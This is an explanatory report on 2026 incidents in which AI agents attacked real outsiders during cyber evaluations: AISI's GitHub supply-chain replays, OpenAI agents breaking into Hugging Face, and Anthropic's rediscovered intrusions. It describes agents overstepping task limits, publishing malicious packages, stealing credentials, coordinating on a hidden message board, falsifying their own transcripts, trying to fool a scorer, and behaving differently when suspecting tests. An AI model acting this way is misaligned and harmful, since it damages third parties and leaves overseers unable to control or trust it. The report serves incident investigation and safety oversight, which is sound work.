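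The word "motivated" in AISI's hypothesis need not imply a wish or a guilty conscience. Developers train agents partly by rewarding completed tasks. When the evidence about an obstacle is ambiguous, a model that concludes it is allowed to proceed will finish more often than one that concludes it must stop. Training would then strengthen the habit of reaching the convenient conclusion, whether or not it was true. This explanation is plausible, but AISI calls its evidence for it relatively indirect. People with access to Anthropic's training records could check it properly, and AISI recommends that they do.

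The study also shows why an investigator needs the model's raw reasoning. Developers often provide only a summary of the chain of thought, written by another model. When AISI ran its replays with summaries, between 15 and 45 per cent of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained text that looked like a refusal to continue. AISI believes these refusals came from the model writing the summaries, not from the agent. The record of the original incident also contains an apparent refusal of this kind. An investigator who saw only the summary might wrongly report that the agent had refused to carry out the attack and then gone ahead with it.

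### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) looked at all nine of the Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions and studied the worst in most depth. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports the main result, which is that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of replays from a particular point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three newer models. In Anthropic's replays, the rate for Mythos 5 also fell to 13 per cent when its reasoning mentioned the danger.

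Anthropic found that attention to the danger greatly reduced the attacks, while AISI supplied one fact after another about the danger and saw no reduction. The two organisations measured different decisions, which may explain the difference. Anthropic counted how often the model started an attack. AISI restarted the model when it had already created an account, posted a trap and prepared to submit the code. Mythos 5's answers became more favourable to the attack as it progressed, so a warning would probably have more effect at the start.

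The danger also appeared in different places. AISI put facts into the notes, which the model could read without weighing them, as it apparently did in many replays. A danger that appears in the model's reasoning is already part of its deliberation. This would explain why the order not to attack worked so much better than the clarifications, since an order applies directly to the next action without requiring the model to infer anything.

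However, an agent that reasons about harm may still attack. In a broader set of simulations at AISI, 40 per cent of the runs in which Mythos 5 attacked contained explicit reasoning about real-world consequences. Prompting an agent to consider the danger looks like a worthwhile precaution because it takes little effort, but neither study suggests that an operator could rely on it instead of blocking outgoing traffic.

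### GPT-6 Astra and the hundred scenarios

AISI built a separate evaluation of 100 invented scenarios to test whether the behaviour would arise elsewhere, which a replay cannot show because it starts from one unusual transcript. In each scenario, the agent receives a hacking challenge with a stated target and notes on earlier failed attempts. The simulated internet contains outsiders, such as the maintainers of open-source projects, whom the agent could attack to try to get further. AISI tracks the agent through five stages: investigating an outsider, developing an attack, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and delivering malicious code.

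AISI published the first results in September, after testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with the cyber classifiers off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Attacks counted even if they failed, since *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), by Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, includes code in the delivery stage whether the simulated maintainer accepted or blocked it.

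Astra also asked for permission, which the two older OpenAI models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The reply was partly to blame, because it left the decision to Astra. But when AISI tried stricter instructions that confined Astra to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target.

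In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results for eight models in the same evaluation. Their rates were 32 per cent for Astra and 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are slightly higher than September's, which is a reason to treat the figures as approximate.

| Model | Developer | Simulated runs | Runs that reached the delivery stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
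| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The models gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that the attack would be out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5, which had a perfect score, mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. One Mythos 5 agent, for example, gave up after failing to get a working email address and a GitHub account. A model that stops because of such obstacles may go further when they are lower, and so may a more skilled successor. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably an underestimate, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

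### Better training, or better at spotting a test?

Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 in both organisations' studies. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the organisations disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the difference.

Training is the explanation that favours Anthropic, and AISI's data give it some support. The later models mostly said they were stopping because the attack was wrong or outside the task, as one would hope from a model that had learned to respect limits.

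AISI cannot confidently credit training for the newer Anthropic models' improvement, because those models were far more likely than Mythos 5 to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Models that suspect such a test generally do not attack, though AISI does not claim that this awareness accounts for the whole improvement.

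Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in 0.3 per cent of runs across the hundred scenarios, or one run in 300. When AISI placed the same model in the middle of the July attack, it frequently continued the attack. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* cites an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. These tests count different things, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. In the two sets of simulated runs with rates for both models, though, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5, by a factor of less than three in one set and about 200 in the other.

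The models probably did improve somewhat, but the best scores are weak evidence of how much. Both explanations can be true, since the same training could teach a model to respect limits and to recognise when someone is checking. Tests that the models do not recognise as tests would provide better evidence, but they are getting harder to build.

### From simulated rates to real use

These percentages don't measure the chance that a customer's agent will attack somebody. AISI had switched off the filters, set the agents a hacking task and told them that earlier attempts had failed. Even in the July evaluation, most of the unsanctioned actions came from a single agent. Anthropic's 83 per cent measures what Mythos 5 does after reaching a point in that agent's transcript, not how often agents reach that point.

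The models' suspicions also distort the rates. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it would in real life, making the rate too high. If it suspects that its conduct is being tested, it may behave unusually well, and the rate will be too low. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so there is no reason to think they cancel out.

This problem affects Astra's results most. In 89 per cent of its runs in the later study, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other models. AISI therefore left Astra out of its main analysis of the July replays.

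AISI recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's output states that nothing is real. Its reasons are that the attacks broke the limits of the task even if the model correctly took the people it attacked to be fictional, and that a model's statement that it is in a simulation is weak evidence that it is in one. The July agent made such statements about real people, and OpenAI has reported signs of the same suspicion in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic, where the work is real. AISI's recommendation seems right, especially for the runs in which it had specified that only local systems were in scope, because an agent can respect that limit whether or not it takes the wider internet to be real.

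Simulations are better at comparing models under the same conditions, isolating the effect of a change in the notes, and showing that a behaviour was not a one-off. Six of the eight models AISI tested delivered malicious code at least once, so the behaviour was not a one-off in hacking exercises. AISI offers no evidence about other kinds of work. A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model is safe. A model that made no attacks in 300 runs could still have a true attack rate of nearly 1 per cent, and a large company may run its agents thousands of times a day.

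Real use also has safeguards that AISI removed for its simulations, so its results cannot show how many of the attacks those safeguards would have stopped. OpenAI designed its standard filters to block attacks like Astra's, and Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. However, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents.

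## The Hugging Face break-in and its private investigators

Two weeks before AISI's agents tried to deceive strangers on GitHub, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents took control of parts of its live systems and copied private code during a test that OpenAI had meant to keep on its own machines. The fullest public accounts come from OpenAI and from three outside researchers it invited to examine the agents' records.

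### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each exercise names a flaw that the agent must use to retrieve a flag, as in AISI's test. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from an internal package store that could reach the internet.

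Many of the exercises were accidentally impossible because the named flaw could not lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93 per cent of the exercises the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did next. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible exercise noticed that others were using the same package store and that it could leave short messages there, so it asked for help. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but over the next five days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

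Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it and received full marks, because OpenAI had not set up a check on how they obtained it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check this. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected, which led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs.

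On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and it posted them on the board. The next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal information. By the afternoon another agent could run commands on those servers, and hundreds of agents had dropped other projects to join in. About 700 eventually took part. According to OpenAI, they ran commands in 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system, gained administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the outside researchers never learned why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

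About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist at hard tasks and collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which later took two unsanctioned actions in AISI's test.

### Who noticed, and who told whom

Staff at OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour well before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating through the package store, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic caused the package store to fail, and responders found that agents had given themselves administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog, and resumed cyber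 tests on 7 July. By the following day, agents had set up a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or see why communication between agents mattered. This may be true, but no one outside OpenAI has published a check of it.

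Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. On 13 July it contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were using a Modal customer's sandbox as a base for the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. By then it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

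OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents were now attacking the company's infrastructure. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They alerted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. The two companies now had strong evidence that they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

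OpenAI therefore took a week after the attack ended to discover its part in it, and the alert that led to the discovery concerned a different attack. Hugging Face may have had a useful clue earlier, since its evidence included an OpenAI address, but OpenAI does not say in its description of the incident when Hugging Face found the address. OpenAI also does not say there whether anyone told the person whose account the agents had used for storage on an outside service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1".

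The only documented notice to a public authority came from the victim. Hugging Face said in its 16 July announcement that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's timeline of the incident gives many events to the minute but lists no notice to any government body. OpenAI could have told officials privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

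The published accounts of the investigation also mention no role for CAISI, AISI or any other state institute. Both CAISI and AISI already had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, whose *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits CAISI's experts with finding two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI therefore had relevant skills, but it could not demand the records. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later clarified that AISI's own incident was separate.

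Some official scrutiny came much later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

### Three researchers, six days on site

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave. AISI has also enlisted METR to review its own incident. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about US$400,000. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the models and their instructions, actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July.

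The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. They also received the contents of the message board, most of it late on the final day. They could not tell how much of the attack these records covered, and said so in their first draft. On 3 August they proposed that OpenAI give them a much fuller set. OpenAI replied that this would take substantial extra time and chose to let them continue with what they had.

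The investigators tested how complete the records were during a second visit, on 5 and 6 August. They picked messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which they already had. This time they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set.

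Wijk and colleagues discovered only on the extra visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after the second visit, the public would have read an account based on less than a third of the evidence, without one of the most serious findings. The investigators deserve credit for testing the sample, and OpenAI for responding to the result, but the decision to continue was OpenAI's.

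In other respects the access was unusually good. The investigators read the agents' raw chains of thought, which AISI's experiments had shown to be more reliable than summaries, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not query the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This precaution was sensible, but it meant they could not restart the agents after changing a fact, as AISI and Anthropic later did with Mythos 5.

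They also had far more text than three people could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered some of the attacking agents, to search and summarise the transcripts. Sol made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its write-up did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators saw no specific case of Sol lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Their counts, such as the 700 agents that joined the attack, come from Sol's classifications and are best read as estimates.

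### What the agents knew

Before the outside investigators published their findings, the agents' motives seemed fairly innocent. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's own technical review in late July, suggested that the agents might not have regarded their work as cheating. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the review, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

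The transcripts contradict part of this account. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, and then joined in. One gave its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but had no access to what they had written beforehand. A victim's investigation can therefore establish the damage well but misjudge how far the agents recognised that the attack was unethical or outside their task.

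Ethical reasoning sometimes changed what an agent did. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of some data, another successfully vetoed the idea because it would be "social engineering outside the sandbox", although the second agent was probably taking part in the break-in itself. But such restraint was rare, and the agents often treated the board as an authority that could approve their plans.

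None of the agents alerted a human. The investigators found between three and six that considered it, and one reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. A developer therefore can't count on one agent to report another, at least when nobody has told it how or given it a channel.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the outside researchers, from METR and Redwood, both published on 26 August. The researchers' joint report had partly informed OpenAI's, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The two reports largely agree on the sequence of events but disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the exercises, while Wijk and colleagues concluded in the joint report that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

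The outsiders' explanation fits the evidence better. The agents could already calculate every flag, and many were confident that their exercise had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer would have been of little use to them. Some agents downloaded private files from a related set of exercises, but these files could have served either purpose, and the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim. OpenAI could reduce the temptation to steal answers by keeping them out of reach, but that would not remove the motive of agents that were studying the scorer to get around the check on their own conduct.

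The reports also appear to conflict over the agents' tampering with their records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The outside investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their set, in which an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI may also have meant attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which the investigators agree did not seem to succeed. The falsified entries they found were small and obvious tests. But this disagreement is more worrying than the one about motive, because every later finding about an agent depends on the accuracy of its transcript.

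In a smaller discrepancy, OpenAI counted 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials that an agent posted on 10 July, while the private investigators counted two. Someone with access to both sets of records could probably resolve this quickly.

### What nobody outside could check

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of what an independent investigation should cover. It wanted investigators to examine the agents' conduct, trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

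OpenAI got the narrower kind of investigation. The agreed scope left out the causes in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and remedies. It also left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. So the outside investigators could establish in detail what the agents had done, but not whether the people in charge of them had made reasonable decisions.

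OpenAI did publish on several of these subjects. It found that its research model had cheated more as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. It also claimed that its new system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The first claim is unflattering to the company, but readers have to take all of them largely on trust. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI says helped validate its understanding of the incident. But CrowdStrike worked on the response as an expert assisting OpenAI's lawyers, an arrangement that American companies often use to keep such work confidential in later lawsuits.

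The decision on 27 June to let the agents continue is the best example of what the outside investigators did not examine. The agents' transcripts cannot show what the on-call staff had seen or who approved the restart on 7 July, and the investigators' interviews covered the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data.

### Investigation by invitation

This private investigation was fast. The outside investigators were inside OpenAI 16 days after the attack ended, and they published about six weeks after it ended. Investigations of serious air accidents often take more than a year. The investigation also drew on expertise that few public bodies have and on computing power that OpenAI could provide at once. An official investigator with a legal order but no means of searching more than a thousand very long transcripts might have learned less.

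The investigation's weakness was that OpenAI controlled its terms. The company decided whether to admit investigators at all, which dates they could study and which records they received, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. It let the investigators quote only 30 of the more than 100 passages of raw reasoning used in their private version, so they had to paraphrase others. They were free to tell readers whether the redactions had removed anything important, and they state at the top of the report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

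Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, several of which were probably unwelcome to OpenAI. Still, accident investigators with legal powers, such as the NTSB, do not face this pressure, because they do not depend on an airline's invitation.

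The terms can also become stricter from one project to the next. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood took part in a separate pilot at OpenAI, an "embedded" evaluation in which outsiders work inside the company and study its internal systems. They examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents and could speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices it issued never left the premises.

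OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. Some secrecy was justified, because a detailed description of weaknesses in a monitoring system could help someone evade it. But readers of the summary cannot tell whether OpenAI removed anything, or whether any details it removed were dangerous or embarrassing. The researchers had also not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the problems affecting its released products.

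In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for further assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Apollo's published terms are better on this point. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. However, Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

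| | Hugging Face investigation | Embedded pilot | Apollo's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | 21 July to 11 August | Four months, agreed in November |
| Outside researchers | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Public result | Report with redactions | Broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports planned |
| What OpenAI may redact | Any non-public information | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
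| What outsiders may reveal about redactions | Whether important information is missing | Nothing independently | How redactions affect the conclusions |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outsiders the same access as employees. That access would matter after another break-in, because investigators who had it could look for records that OpenAI had not thought, or had not wanted, to hand over. The November agreements, as announced, are for planned assessments of models and safeguards, so after another incident OpenAI would apparently still decide whether to call in investigators and what they could ask.

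## Incidents that developers found in old test records

When OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic did not know whether its own agents had done anything similar. It began searching its stored test records on 23 July and by the next day had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, says that the two victims the company had managed to reach had not detected the activity, and they might never have learned of it without the search.

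### How a retrospective review works

A developer can search the transcript of a run months later, but the volume makes this difficult. The runs in which Anthropic's agents attacked outsiders each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and one transcript contains more than 2,000 actions.

A review narrows the records in stages. The developer decides which stored runs to search, and a simple program picks out those with signs of internet access, such as a web address. The program takes little computing power, but it also picks out many harmless runs, since an agent can mention a website without visiting it. An AI model then reads the selected runs and flags any in which the agent seems to have attacked an outsider. People check the flagged runs, identify any victims and contact them.

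Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 cyber evaluation runs in which the company thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. To save time, it had an AI agent do the searching. The review found three incidents, which involved six runs. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

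Anthropic then searched much more widely. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, and Claude read those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

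Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the method, but all four came from tests built by the same contractor, so it shows little about whether the scan would catch a different kind of incident. An agent's reasoning can also mislead the model that reads the transcripts, as it did Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor. In Anthropic's tests on the worst transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the agent's actions when it could read the reasoning and about half when it could not. That monitor was not the scan that found the incident, but the result suggests that a reviewing model should also read each record without the agent's explanations.

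The result also depends on what Anthropic considers severe. It later disclosed a group of incidents that it judged less serious. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which relays a Bloomberg report, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent police a false tip in a murder case, and other agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website. Anthropic said the real consequences were minimal, though detectives who have to sort through tips might consider an invented witness more serious.

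### A connection that nobody knew was open

All four serious incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, which also tested models for OpenAI. The instructions told the agent that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither had known the connection was open. AISI, by contrast, had opened its connection deliberately. Nobody monitored the accidental connection because they believed it did not exist. Being told that it had no internet access also gave the agent a reason to think that anything it could reach was part of the exercise, and the instructions set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

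In one test, Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real company's web address, and Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In another test, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The agent, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 addresses looking for the machine and broke into an unrelated company's application.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times. Between these attempts, it broke into an outsider's machine, collected login credentials and read one person's private information.

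Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. The fictional company's files included instructions for employees to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Mythos 5 published a malicious package there under that name. It needed an email address to register, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that it could use to get an address. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but fifteen real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company and leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database.

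In the other three incidents, the agent turned to outsiders after failing to reach or break into its intended target. The impossible exercises at OpenAI and the faulty instructions at AISI had put agents in much the same position. Telling agents that they can end a broken task without penalty may be an easy partial remedy, provided the command for ending it works. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with that instruction added, the model always quit within four turns of finding its target down.

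### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its task. The agents had been told there was no internet, so in Anthropic's view they "arguably reasonably" took real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models then involved, stopped its attack when it identified the target as real.

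Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now thought the models' reasoning had been biased, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and that they had been reckless, because they pursued the task even when this could cause harm. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

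The change came mainly from replaying the transcripts with edits, a method that AISI later used on its own incident. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the added signs. If it had attacked because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, the signs should have made it attack less often. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of replays.

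Reminders of the task's limits became less effective within three turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns. A rule stated once at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore need repeating.

Anthropic replayed the moment when the research model had decided to stop. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts, so July's best example of good behaviour may have been mostly luck.

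The original explanation fits Opus 4.7 better. The model identified the company as real but acted on the assumption that the organisers had arranged its participation. When the researchers posted a notice prohibiting access on the company's system, the rate at which the model acted against the company fell from about 69 to 23 per cent. An explicit note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Acting without checking was reckless, but clear instructions would probably have prevented the attack.

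Anthropic also thinks one of its own training decisions probably contributed to Mythos 5's misbehaviour. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which included a few early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version without these exercises much more usable, and Anthropic chose it, although its alignment scores were slightly worse. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake. Outsiders could not have discovered this probable cause from the incident transcripts.

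The September assessment may also need revising. Using its methods for examining a model's internal activity, Anthropic found only weak hints that Mythos 5 privately doubted its own claims, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic also believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack, but its own tests make this less reassuring. In simulated coding tasks that were unrelated to hacking and that the agent could not finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59 per cent of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never tried.

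### What a report can establish in a week

Anthropic published its July report a week after the search began. This speed let the victims start repairs and other developers check their own tests. The report also disclosed many details, including the number of runs and the dates of discovery and notice. Anthropic warned that the report reflected its current understanding and that three incidents were too few to compare models.

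Even so, its account was incomplete. It said that Opus 4.7 had gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data, but left out that the agent had deleted a user's account, which the September assessment includes. It also said that the earliest incidents dated from April, but the January incident later came to light.

The explanation was much less reliable than the facts because it rested largely on the agents' own reasoning. A reader can quickly see what an agent wrote in its chain of thought, but testing whether the reasoning was sound took weeks of experiments. Companies also have an incentive to prefer the operational explanation, since a misconfigured connection is easier to fix than a flawed model. Anthropic used that explanation to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's.

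*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action is not enough to show that a model is misaligned, because the model may have acted for benign reasons. The cause affects the remedy, since a simple filter may stop a confused model but not one deliberately trying to get round it. A report written within days can describe what happened and list whom the company has told, while leaving the cause open.

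### Four developers, one contractor

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular warned OpenAI that its models had broken into a real website. OpenAI made the break-in public on 4 August, and Meta disclosed an incident from Irregular's tests the following day. Google did not confirm one from May until September, after a press report.

| Incident | Date of event | Discovery | Notice to victims | Publication |
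|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | April 2026 or later | 24 July | 27 July, though one victim was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | August or early September | By 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI | Unknown | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Unknown | 4 August |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
| Google | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report |

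Anthropic's entries are the most complete, and they show that most of the delay came before discovery. Anthropic contacted the victims within three days of finding the first three incidents and told the public within six. But the victim of the January intrusion waited at least six months to hear of it, by which time a company may have deleted the logs it would need to check the damage.

Google's delay is harder to judge. Google may have confirmed the May incident promptly if it learned of it only in September, but it chose to stay silent if it already knew when Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta published theirs between 30 July and 5 August. The date a company learned of an incident is therefore as important as the date it published, because outsiders need both to tell a slow search from a decision not to disclose.

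A contractor that works for several developers is well placed to notice problems they share, and Irregular's warning to OpenAI shows how useful this can be. But a contractor also needs to keep its clients and explain its own mistakes. Irregular was conducting its own investigation in July.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still described the review as a plan. By 9 September, Anthropic and METR had signed an agreement covering all four incidents. It runs for eight weeks, and they can extend it if both agree. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

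Under the agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. This access is broader than what OpenAI gave its outside investigators. METR could use it to check whether Anthropic's scans missed anything and to ask staff why nobody tested the connection before the evaluations began. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who controls what METR may publish.

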